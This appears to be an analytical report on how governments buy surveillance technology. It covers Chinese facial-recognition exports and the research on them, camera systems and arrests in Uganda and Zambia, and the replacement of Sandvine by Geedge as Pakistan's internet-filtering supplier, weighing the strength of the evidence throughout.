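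| Time of purchase | From China, by autocracies and weak democracies | From China, by mature democracies | From the US, by autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the unrest | −0.020 (0.022) | 0.027 (0.042) | 0.053 (0.083) |
| Same year | 0.097 (0.048) | −0.071 (0.053) | 0.236 (0.139) |
| One year after | −0.016 (0.013) | 0.009 (0.026) | −0.132 (0.086) |
| Two years after | 0.024 (0.016) | −0.026 (0.035) | 0.074 (0.072) |

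Autocracies and weak democracies are about 10 percentage points more likely to buy facial recognition from China in a year of high unrest. That estimate is only just twice its standard error, and without the controls it falls to 7.3 points, which is less than twice its standard error. Purchases do not rise before the unrest, so governments do not seem to be buying in anticipation of it. Mature democracies do not buy more when unrest is high, and China's other advanced exports show no clear response to unrest.

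The paper finds no significant rise in American sales when governments face unrest, and concludes that these governments want Chinese technology in particular. That conclusion is too strong, because the American estimate for the same year is large and positive but so imprecise that it is consistent with either no response or a strong one.

The records are annual, so they don't show whether a purchase came before or after protests in the same year. GDELT's events also include actions by governments as well as by protesters. One example in the paper is a headline about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. Some of the "unrest" is therefore repression, and part of the finding may be that governments buy surveillance AI in years when they are already arresting people.

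Autocracies and weak democracies also import more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, while Chinese investment in their infrastructure stays the same. Together these results are good evidence of selection, because they suggest that governments buy surveillance AI as part of a wider effort to hold on to power.

### The decline in election quality

Beraja and colleagues then looked at whether politics got worse in the countries that bought facial recognition during unrest. They used NELDA, a dataset on elections around the world, to build an index from 27 questions, such as whether the government harassed the opposition, whether the media were biased and whether riots followed the vote. Countries that hold no elections get the lowest score.

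Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw election quality fall further from 2005–2007 to the end of the period. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the election-quality index (standard error 0.209). This is large, since the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 among such countries. Controlling for total AI imports, unrest, trade and the size of the economy gives estimates between −0.526 and −0.704. The study found no consistent change in mature democracies.

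The decline is concentrated in certain parts of the index. The section on peaceful elections fell by 0.774 and the section on election monitors by 0.473, while the section on whether the opposition could compete fairly did not fall (0.091, standard error 0.340). The peaceful elections section includes riots and protests after a vote, which are themselves unrest. A country with a decade of unrest would therefore tend to score high on purchases during unrest and low on peaceful elections, even if its cameras had no effect.

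A second analysis, which follows countries year by year, avoids some of these problems. When purchases and unrest were both high, the index was lower over the following years, and in this analysis the fairness of elections also fell. For smart-city deals, the year-by-year analysis again shows a clear decline, but comparing the start and end of the period gives an estimate of −0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, which could easily be due to chance.

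The authors suggest that the purchases and the decline are "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". They do not say that the purchases caused the decline. Some public summaries are less careful. David Y. Yang's author page on the opinion website Project Syndicate describes a 2024 column by the team as concluding that Chinese facial recognition exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

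The results for American exports are another reason for caution. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during high unrest, election quality fell by 0.671, with a standard error of 0.360. This estimate is slightly larger than the one for Chinese exports but much less precise, and adding controls makes most versions of it even less precise. Surveillance AI may damage elections whoever supplies it, or governments already dismantling their elections may buy from whichever supplier is available. In either case, the Chinese origin of the equipment would matter little.

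### Democratic transitions among heavy and light importers

Beraja and colleagues split the autocracies and weak democracies in their study into two groups, according to how much surveillance AI each had bought from China during high unrest. One of the 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy (4.8 per cent), compared with five of the 23 light importers (21.7 per cent). They suggest that surveillance imports, together with the other tactics governments use during unrest, may entrench non-democratic regimes, though they note that the sample is small.

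Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose that imports made no difference and that the six transitions fell at random among the 44 countries. About three would be expected among the heavy importers. The probability that exactly k of the six fall there is

P(k) = C(21, k) · C(23, 6 − k) / C(44, 6)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k countries from n. For the observed result, k = 1, this gives 706,629 / 7,059,052, or about 0.100. The two-sided test adds every outcome that is at least as unlikely:

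| Transitions among heavy importers | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 |
| 1 (observed) | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.188 |

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this unusual about 19 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5 in 100 before treating a result as more than luck. The comparison is also fragile, because if one more heavy importer had become a democracy, the probability would have risen from 19 to about 42 in 100.

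Even a convincing gap could come from selection, since the heavy importers may also be the governments with the strongest armies and security services.

### Police purchases and later protest inside China

Better evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest comes from inside China, where the government publishes its procurement contracts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines nearly three million of these contracts with 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police or other security agencies bought from firms that make facial recognition. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could recognise at least 30 million people.

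When a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year after buying AI they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs. These changes suggest that police used the systems they bought.

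An economic boom could lead to both protests and police spending, so the team needed a cause of unrest unrelated to police budgets. They used the weather, reasoning that a thunderstorm can affect whether a demonstration happens but doesn't otherwise lead the police to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, including combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimate based on this predicted unrest was larger than the original, at 0.377 with a standard error of 0.084.

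The researchers then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. They measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it, and whether it rose less where police already had more facial recognition. Simply comparing prefectures with and without the technology would have been misleading, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. At an average level of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.918 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced that increase by 0.227, or about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone made no difference.

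The estimated effect of police AI is only about twice its standard error of 0.115, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, and prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. To check this, the researchers estimated the effect of facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which should not affect protest, and found a much smaller one, 0.044. That supports the paper's explanation, though the difference between the two estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error if their errors are independent.

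News reports could also mislead if police with better surveillance were better at keeping protests out of the news. But Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, reported similar numbers of events. The results also held separately for protests, demands and threats, which the authorities are likely to censor to different degrees.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, questions whether such systems can give a regime the control it wants. People who live in fear hide what they think, so software trained on their behaviour learns from misleading data, and its errors harm innocent people. This objection applies most strongly to software that tries to predict who is disloyal. Matching a face in a crowd to an identity photo does not depend on people being honest, although it can still identify the wrong person.

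*AI-tocracy* is therefore reasonable evidence that facial recognition can reduce protest where police have good records, many cameras and staff to act on the results. Importing governments may have none of these. The Heilongjiang contract covered 30 million people, and it was useful to police only because the state could match their faces to names. A government without a comparable register of photographs would get less from the same software.

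The domestic market also helps explain why China leads in exports. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture that had just seen unusually high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, including products for private customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think police data and contract revenue gave these firms an advantage. Exports were still uncommon, with 176 deals among 7,837 firms.

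### The voluntary sales bans

China's lean towards autocracies could have arisen because American companies stopped selling to them. Three of the 23 American firms in the trade data announced limits on their sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. IBM's policy excluded certain types of regime, Microsoft's excluded police departments and Google's excluded all governments.

The bans are unlikely to have caused most of China's lean towards autocracies and weak democracies in surveillance AI, because the estimated lean was already large before them. When Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis using only deals up to 2017, less than half of the data, the lean was 0.166, compared with 0.222 over the whole period. The estimate up to 2017 is less certain, with a standard error of 0.099, and the bans could have added a little to the lean.

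American sales changed in the opposite direction from what the bans would predict. Up to 2017 they leaned towards mature democracies by 0.230 (standard error 0.104), but that lean disappears over the full period, so later American deals must have gone to autocracies and weak democracies more often than earlier ones did. Twenty American firms had no such ban and may have taken business that IBM, Microsoft and Google turned down, although the study does not trace customers from one seller to another.

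In their column, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) proposed public regulation of the trade, comparing lost civil liberties abroad to pollution, a harm that the buyer and seller do not bear. The trade data end in 2021, only two years after the United States blacklisted the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, so they offer little evidence on whether such rules would work.

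## Safe-city camera systems in Uganda, Zambia and other African countries

The cross-country studies compare totals and scores, so they cannot show how a camera contract might lead to an arrest. For that to happen, the camera has to work and send its pictures to a command centre, someone there has to recognise a person, and officers have to find that person. Uganda has one of the fullest public records of this process because campaigners, journalists and the police have each described parts of it.

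### How Uganda got its cameras

Kampala's first street cameras date from 2007, when Uganda hosted a Commonwealth summit and wanted to watch the delegates' routes. *Surveillance State* (2022), a report by the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness, notes doubts about whether the cameras worked and cites an article that called them scarecrows.

In 2017, after a series of murders around Kampala, President Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled since 1986, ordered the present system of cameras for towns and highways across the country. Parliament voted 60 billion shillings (about $18 million) to begin the work. In late 2018 it approved a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank, although its economy committee warned that the loan was too expensive. Members of parliament told Unwanted Witness that parliament had never seen the contract with Huawei. The price was $126 million, according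 to *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), an article from the Kampala newspaper The Observer copied on the blog ugdailyeye.

Huawei delivered the first 900 cameras in August 2018. By the time of the Unwanted Witness report, Kampala had 3,233, all working. Other towns, highways and border points had 2,319, but the national command centre could view only 740 of these, less than a third, and 576 had no connection to the national network.

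### Huawei engineers and Bobi Wine's messages

The best-known allegation about Huawei in Uganda is that its technicians helped police read an opposition politician's messages, which has little to do with cameras. It comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation that Kaieteur News (2019), a Guyanese newspaper, reprinted. In 2018 a police surveillance unit was ordered to intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician whose real name is Robert Kyagulanyi. Its officers tried for days to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, failed, and asked for help from Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices. A senior officer told the Journal that the technicians took two days to get in. The unit could then read a WhatsApp group that Wine used with his circle, and the authorities blocked his planned street rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

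If this account is right, Uganda already had the software but lacked the skill to use it, the same difficulty Feldstein found among other importers. Two days of skilled labour from abroad would have made the difference. An export control on cameras would not have prevented that help, and no project database would record it.

The Journal interviewed more than a dozen senior security officials and used classified police documents that named the engineers. It found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work or that Beijing was spying. It also found nothing specific to Huawei's equipment that made the interception possible.

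Huawei denied ever hacking and said it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do so. A Ugandan government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies, but denied that the government was targeting Wine. BSS's *Uganda, Zambia deny Huawei helped spy on political opponents* (2019) reported that, after the story was published, a presidential spokesman called it totally false and the Chinese embassy in Kampala called it fake news.

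The story comes from this one investigation, but many later retellings have added to it. Kisakye, a journalist at The Observer, summarises a later Unwanted Witness report as saying that the hacking led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election. The Journal's 2019 article described only the arrests of 2018.

### The arrests of November 2020

The evidence that Ugandan police used cameras against protesters is firmer, because the police said they did. On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, security forces arrested Wine shortly before a campaign rally, and protests broke out in Kampala and other towns. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that security forces killed 54 people in the crackdown.

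Police then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find "some of" the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Later versions often left out "some of." Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* retold the same report as if the cameras had led police to all 836. The Observer's article attributed more than 1,000 arrests to Huawei's facial recognition and quoted an unnamed Huawei official who said the company's work had stopped at installation.

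Uganda's purchase led to arrests, but nobody outside the police can say how many. The police statement also does not make clear whether software matched faces automatically or officers looked through the footage themselves, which they could have done with any brand of camera. It is also unclear how many of the people identified from footage would have been arrested without it. The killings did not require cameras, which fits the finding in Carter and Carter's Africa paper that Huawei transfers had essentially no effect on large-scale violence.

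### After the 2026 election

Reports of enforced disappearances, torture and arbitrary arrests of perceived opponents have increased since Uganda voted again in January 2026, according to the UN human rights office, cited in Global Issues' *Fear grows as freedoms shrink in Uganda* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) describes soldiers seizing government critics, holding them incommunicado and then handing them over for bogus prosecutions.

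The police do not seem to have made a statement about cameras in 2026 comparable to the one in 2020. Kampala's cameras had been in place for years by then, so their installation can't explain a rise in abuses after the election. The cameras may have helped soldiers find people, but soldiers need little more than an address to seize a well-known critic.

The police say they use the cameras against ordinary crime. In June 2026, security agencies arrested more than 2,300 people in and around Kampala in two weeks, after public alarm about kidnappings, robberies and murders. allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026) notes that the police were relying more on cameras at the time. With so many arrests, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether police were also using the footage against political opponents.

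### Zambia: a system that outlived the government that bought it

Zambia's governments have come to power through competitive elections, and voters removed the ruling party in 2021. Two Chinese firms worked there, ZTE on street cameras and Huawei mainly on networks and data centres.

Zambia's home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract with ZTE for the camera project in January 2013, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*. That September the minister, Edgar Lungu, had to cancel it after a public outcry over alleged corruption in the bidding. Lungu became president in 2015, and his government revived the project. In 2016 China Development Bank lent $178.5 million, 85 per cent of the contract price, and in 2017 the British branch of Citibank lent another $78.6 million. Together the loans exceed the contract price, and AidData's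 record does not explain the difference.

Construction was due to finish in November 2020, but AidData had found no evidence of completion by February 2022. When Zambia's new government opened the national command centre, 116 districts had police radio and only four had street cameras, according to the Lusaka Times. Much of the apparent surveillance spending had therefore gone to radios, communication towers and buildings. News Diggers, a Zambian newspaper, reported that a member of parliament from the new ruling party asked why the government was spending so much on cameras when some areas had no police.

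ITWeb Africa reported that Jack Mwiimbu, the minister who opened the centre, had told reporters his government would not have considered the project at that price. He now runs a surveillance system that his opponents chose. A new government and its successors inherit such a system even if the new government objects to the cost.

Huawei's Smart Zambia project ran into the same money problems. *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) draws on interviews with officials in Lusaka between 2016 and 2023. Finance ministry staff thought Huawei's prices were inflated, citing an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, but they did not object formally because the president wanted the project. The procurement authority approved the contract only after the government had signed it. Li found that the officials were concerned about cost and debt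 rather than surveillance itself. Their concerns still affected the project, and its surveillance equipment never got beyond limited pilot zones. Zambia defaulted on its debt in 2020, and in 2022 the new government cancelled what remained of the second phase. The new government's advisers also considered a planned expansion of Lusaka's cameras politically risky.

The clearest case of repression in Zambia involved phones. According to the Journal's investigation, two Huawei experts working in the telecoms regulator's offices located a group of bloggers who had criticised Lungu, and stayed in contact with the police units sent to arrest them in Solwezi. There is supporting evidence for this account that is lacking for the Ugandan part of the investigation. Months before the article appeared, Lungu's party wrote on its Facebook page that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed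 to track" the bloggers. The party's spokesman also said on the record that the regulator works with Huawei to find people who spread "fake news". The party may have exaggerated to frighten other critics, but it had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's role.

After the story was published, Zambia's government spokeswoman called it malicious. Huawei said it had done no business with the police cybercrime squad and had never sold a safe-city system in Zambia. The second claim fits the record of ZTE's contract, although *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (Reuters, in BusinessLive, 2019) lists Zambia among the buyers of Huawei's cameras.

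### Eleven countries and $2 billion

The widest survey of these systems is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* (March 2026), edited by Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published it with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of about 50 activists, analysts and academics. The network's researchers wrote it with Open Society Foundation funding, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

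The eleven governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and vehicle tracking, according to the institute's own summary, carried by IPS in *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies supplied equipment in all eleven countries. Firms from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell in the region.

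The institute calls $2 billion a minimum. The total is too low because two of the eleven countries had no figures, public accounts in the other nine were incomplete, and governments often keep such spending secret. But contract prices can also overstate how much surveillance a country has. Much of Zambia's contract, for example, covered radios.

The evidence of repressive use varies much more than the headlines suggest:

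| Country | What is reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Cameras helped police find some of those arrested in November 2020 | The police confirmed it |
| Zambia | Huawei staff helped police track opposition bloggers | The ruling party said so and the government later denied it; phones, not cameras |
| Kenya | Facial recognition monitored the youth-led protests | Reports, without a confirmed number of arrests |
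| Mozambique | Cameras stand where the opposition is strong | Location of the cameras, which suggests a motive but does not show use |
| Zimbabwe | Government critics fear that facial recognition targets them | Fear of use |

Mozambique's cameras may be in opposition areas because the government wants to watch its opponents, but opposition parties are often strongest in cities, where any police force would put cameras. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but different voting patterns.

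Claims about Zimbabwe have become stronger with little sign of new evidence. The institute's March summary reported only that critics feared being targeted. In April, Wakabi said in IPS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that both Uganda and Zimbabwe were using facial recognition to suppress dissent. For Zimbabwe, the March wording is safer to rely on.

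Fear of the cameras is still a harm. Wakabi says activists and journalists stay away from protests because police might identify them later. The cameras can have this effect even when they are not connected, as long as people believe they are. The effect is hard to measure because people who stay home for fear of cameras are hard to distinguish from people who stay home for other reasons.

### Loans tied to equipment

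A poor government can buy a system costing hundreds of millions of dollars because the seller's country lends it the money. A tied loan must be spent with a particular supplier or with suppliers from the lender's country. Roberts and Wakabi write that the Chinese loans in their study are "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". An earlier Institute of Development Studies report found that Chinese banks offered large loans for safe-city packages from Huawei and ZTE.

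Tied loans weaken the argument that a buyer refused by one seller would go to another. A ministry with a Chinese loan for ZTE's cameras cannot spend it on Bosch's, and if the loan falls through, it may have no money for any cameras. The loans also tie the buyer to the vendor after the purchase. Wakabi points out that governments come to depend on the vendor for maintenance, management and upgrades, which gives the vendor continuing influence over how well the system works.

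Western banks have also helped pay for these systems. In Uganda, the British bank Standard Chartered lent the money, and Huawei arranged insurance from Sinosure, China's state export insurer, at a cost of $9.2 million. Such insurance repays the lender if the borrower defaults, so a Chinese state company carried much of the risk. Citibank made its loan to Zambia through its British branch. Measures aimed only at Chinese lenders would not have covered either loan.

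### Whether crime fell

Governments nearly always justify these systems as a defence against crime or terrorism. The eleven-country study found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced either. According to the study, Senegal and Zambia bought the systems without a terrorist threat or a serious crime problem. Hardly anyone seems to have measured the cameras' effect, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they don't work.

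The most specific claim of success comes from Huawei, which sold the system. The company says that crime in the region fell by 46 per cent after it installed 1,800 cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a police command centre in Nairobi, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. The figure includes no comparison with places that had no cameras. Crime may have been falling there too, or people in the region may have reported less of it to the police.

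Uganda could have produced better evidence because Kampala's 18 police divisions got cameras before other towns did. An evaluator could have compared robberies in the two groups before and after each stage, if the police had released consistent crime records. Violent crime still caused public alarm in Kampala in June 2026, but the city might have had more of it without the cameras.

Campaigners mainly claim that the cameras do little against crime and that they are powerful against dissent. These claims are in some tension, because cameras that fail against robbers because they are broken or unwatched should fail against protesters too. Both can be true if police give political cases more staff and attention than they give a stolen phone, which is plausible in Uganda after November 2020. Identification may also be easier after a protest, because police know when and where it happened and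 may already have photographs of the organisers. Nobody has tested this by comparing how officers in a command centre spend their time.

### Whether the buyer or the seller matters more

Many researchers on African politics think the debate about Chinese technology focuses on the wrong party. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) argues that most governments want to choose technologies for their own purposes without siding with Washington or Beijing, and that Chinese products are one part of a worldwide market in intrusive tools. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022, part 4 of 6) made a similar point about Kenya, linking Nairobi's system to the country's own security concerns after gunmen attacked the Westgate shopping centre in 2013. The Global Voices essay *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) observes that corruption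 and presidents' appetite for power existed on the continent long before AI.

Uganda and Zambia are good evidence for this view. Museveni ordered the cameras himself, and Ugandan officers reportedly tried to break into Wine's messages before they asked Huawei for help. Officials and journalists told Li that Lungu wanted Smart Zambia as a showpiece before the 2016 election, and that informal commissions for ministers may also have helped the project go ahead.

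Weak laws then leave the police free to use the systems they have bought. Wakabi says that none of the eleven countries has laws that can balance security against rights. Uganda passed a data protection act in 2019, but it exempts data collected for national security. Western democracies have similar gaps, such as the human oversight that Sania and colleagues described as existing only on paper.

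This argument also fits the difference Carter and Carter found between autocracies and democracies after Huawei transfers. But their study also found more repression in autocracies with Huawei's technology than in similar autocracies without it, which the buyer's politics alone would not explain.

Sellers also create demand. In Mauritius, officials had been discussing a simple upgrade of the police's existing cameras when Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015. Kasenally, who interviewed politicians, journalists and campaigners there, found that the upgrade quickly grew into a large safe-city project. The government first mentioned the project publicly in its 2016/17 budget. The Journal also reported that Chinese officials attended meetings about Huawei's deals in Africa and escorted African intelligence officers to the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. Mauritius would probably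 have bought some cameras anyway, but it probably would not have spent $456 million on them without Huawei's offer.

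## Internet filtering equipment: Sandvine's withdrawal and Geedge's arrival

Unlike the suppliers of the camera systems in Uganda and Zambia, Sandvine, a Canadian maker of deep packet inspection equipment, withdrew from dozens of countries under pressure from journalists, campaigners and eventually the US government. It is the best-documented case of a supplier leaving. Pakistan quickly replaced Sandvine with Geedge Networks, a Chinese competitor whose internal files later leaked.

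### How a national filter works

A government that wants to filter a whole country's internet puts equipment where traffic comes together, such as the stations where undersea cables land, the exchanges that link domestic networks to foreign ones, and the phone companies' networks.

The filter checks each connection's destination, which encryption usually leaves visible, against a list of banned sites. It also compares the size, timing and format of the traffic with known patterns, so it can often recognise a messaging app or a video call without reading the content. The operator sets a rule for each kind of traffic, such as to block it or to slow it until a video will not play. Phone companies know roughly where each phone is, so the operator can also apply a rule to a single province.

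A virtual private network (VPN) gets past simple filters by sending all of a person's internet traffic through one encrypted connection to a server abroad. To block it, a filter has to recognise the VPN connection itself. VPN developers keep disguising these connections and filter makers keep finding new ways to detect them, so a government needs a supplier that continues to update its product.

Filters can also keep logs. A log entry shows an internet address, and the phone company knows which SIM card had that address at the time. If people must show identity documents to buy a SIM card, the log leads to a name.

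Some filters also let the operator redirect a user who opens an unencrypted page to one that installs spyware on their phone or computer.

### Sandvine in Belarus and Egypt

In August 2020, Belarusians protested against a presidential election that they believed Alexander Lukashenko had stolen, and the authorities cut off much of the country's internet for several days. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had used Sandvine's equipment. The following month the company ended its licence agreement in Belarus, saying that someone had inserted custom code into its products to block information during the election. Ending a licence stops updates and technical support but doesn't remove the machines. They can keep blocking a fixed list of websites, though they will gradually get worse at recognising apps and VPNs.

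Sandvine stayed in Egypt for more than four years after that. The evidence of misuse there comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the Egyptian organisation Masaar, which traced mass censorship to the company's equipment. *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), a letter to the company from the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups, draws on much of their work. According to the letter, the censorship disproportionately affected more than a hundred independent news sites and other media critical of the authorities.

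### On and off the Entity List

On 27 February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it, which was normally refused. The only reason given in the department's Federal Register notice (2024) was that Sandvine had supplied deep packet inspection technology to the Egyptian government, which used it to monitor the web on a mass scale, block news and target political actors and human rights activists. CPJ later described the listing as a response to sales to Belarus as well, but the notice does not mention Belarus.

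The listing restricted what Sandvine could buy from the United States but did not directly forbid sales to Egypt, so any effect there depended on the damage to Sandvine's business as a whole. The damage was considerable. Bloomberg Law's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024) described the company as in crisis from February onwards. That summer a group of institutional investors replaced its owners.

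In September 2024 Sandvine, which renamed itself AppLogic Networks in March 2025, announced that it would leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classed as non-democratic, along with others where it judged the threat to digital rights too high. It had already left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. It would end service to Egyptian government customers on 31 March 2025, and to other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries on 31 December 2025. The company promised 1 per cent of its profits to digital rights groups. It admitted that governments had misused its products and that its response had been insufficient.

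The United States announced its decision to remove Sandvine from the list on 21 October 2024, less than eight months after adding it. *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that manages the list, cites the withdrawals, the new leadership, the money for rights groups and a new committee to vet business decisions. Officials presented the case as evidence that the list can change how companies behave. The bureau's legal notice, *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), refers only to information the agency had received and its own review.

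Egypt was the only country named in the original reason for the listing, and Sandvine was still due to serve the Egyptian government for more than five months when the United States removed the company from the list. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital rights group Access Now welcomed Sandvine's reforms as a sign that targeted sanctions can influence companies, but warned against setting a precedent for removing companies too early. The Commerce and State departments promised to monitor whether Sandvine kept its commitments.

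### What leaked from Geedge

Geedge sells technology that resembles China's censorship system, the Great Firewall. Fang Binxing, whom many in China call the father of the Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018. The digital forensics group InterSecLab links Geedge to MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

In September 2025 InterSecLab, Amnesty International, several news organisations and other partners published findings from a leak of more than 100,000 Geedge documents. The leak, which also includes source code, totals 572 gibibytes, according to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026). Geedge's system can filter websites and apps, conduct live surveillance, slow or cut off the internet in chosen regions, identify anonymous users and block VPNs, according to the Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's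 censorship* (2025).

| Client | What the researchers and journalists found |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | One of the first buyers of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway |
| Ethiopia | The same gateway, with the mobile operator Safaricom as a partner |
| Myanmar | The same gateway, with the internet providers Frontiir and Ooredoo as partners; it helps the military enforce a ban on VPNs |
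| Pakistan | A new version of the national filter that Sandvine had supplied |
| "A24" | A national client that nobody has identified |

According to The Globe and Mail, Geedge supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had not had before. Most of the company's known foreign clients were therefore new buyers. Pakistan, where Geedge replaced Sandvine, was the exception.

Geedge also offers more service than earlier vendors did. An expert interviewed by The Globe and Mail recalled that internet providers used to buy ready-made filtering software, load a list of banned sites and leave it alone. Now a government can pay a company to send a team that installs the system on the providers' networks. A Geedge job advertisement that The Globe and Mail found was for people willing to spend three to six months in Pakistan, Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria or India. The advertisement suggests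 where the company hoped to work, but it is not evidence of contracts in the four countries besides Pakistan.

The files are much better evidence of what the product can do than of what governments did with it. A particular client may never have switched on a feature described in a manual. The published findings do not identify anyone police arrested because of a Geedge log. In most countries they cannot show how much censorship has changed, because governments such as Myanmar's were already blocking sites. Human Rights Myanmar says soldiers raided telecoms offices hours before the February 2021 coup and ordered the companies to cut off the internet until they had set up a full list of blocks.

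Geedge and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions, according to The Globe and Mail. But Amnesty matched the leak to shipping records for Pakistan.

### How Pakistan replaced its filter

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, which regulates the country's networks, issued its first tender for a national Web Monitoring System in 2018. The fullest technical account of the system's history is Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a presentation by its technologist Jurre van Bergen. The first system used Sandvine's technology, which reached the government through three Pakistani companies, Inbox, SN Skies and A Hamson. The authority wanted the system to search the web for keywords and block pages that the authority considered immoral. The keyword search did not work well, but the blocking did. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, dates the first system to 2019 instead of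 2018.

Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 as scrutiny of its work there grew. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes the departure to US sanctions, but the US did not list the company until February 2024. Pakistan may already have been looking for a better system, and Sandvine may have been about to lose the business anyway. Neither Sandvine nor the regulator has published a timetable that would settle this.

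Sandvine's withdrawal and Geedge's arrival were close together, whichever came first. An internal Geedge document dated 8 December 2023 records the new system at four sites: an international gateway in Karachi, two of the national telecoms company's telephone exchanges, and a cable landing station. The system's list contained 650,000 web addresses.

Early on, the engineers ran the new system partly on Sandvine's old machines and reused hardware from the American company Niagara Networks that copies traffic from fibre-optic cables. A Hamson, one of the firms that had bought from Sandvine, helped install and maintain the replacement. AppLogic told The Globe and Mail that it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was standard equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. If so, Pakistan lost very little when Sandvine left, because a filter's value lies mainly in its software,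 and Geedge supplied its own.

The new system can do more than the old one. Van Bergen reports that its operators can block VPNs, read unencrypted email, filter websites on mobile networks and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. They can also use the national identity database to see which phone and SIM card visited a website. The regulator itself runs the system and never issued a public tender for it.

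The replacement also seems to have been cheap. Press reports suggest that in November 2023 the government redirected an initial five billion rupees, about $18 million, to a digital infrastructure programme that included this work. Uganda's camera contract with Huawei cost seven times as much. The $18 million may not be the full price, but the cost of changing suppliers seems unlikely to deter a government of Pakistan's size.

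### The Western parts in the Chinese system

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the press summary of its investigation, names Niagara and the French company Thales as suppliers of components for the new filter. Thales provided a licensing tool, which checks that a customer is entitled to run the software. Van Bergen's presentation claims that Geedge's machines will not work without this tool.

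Thales denies this. It told the Dutch outlet Follow the Money that the Chinese software did not depend on its product and that it had nothing to do with the surveillance function, according to a statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). The disagreement matters for export controls because, if Amnesty is right, a French company could in principle make Geedge's existing systems harder to run. But a licence check plays no part in inspecting traffic, so Geedge could probably write or buy a replacement. Losing Thales would then delay Geedge without reducing what its systems can do.

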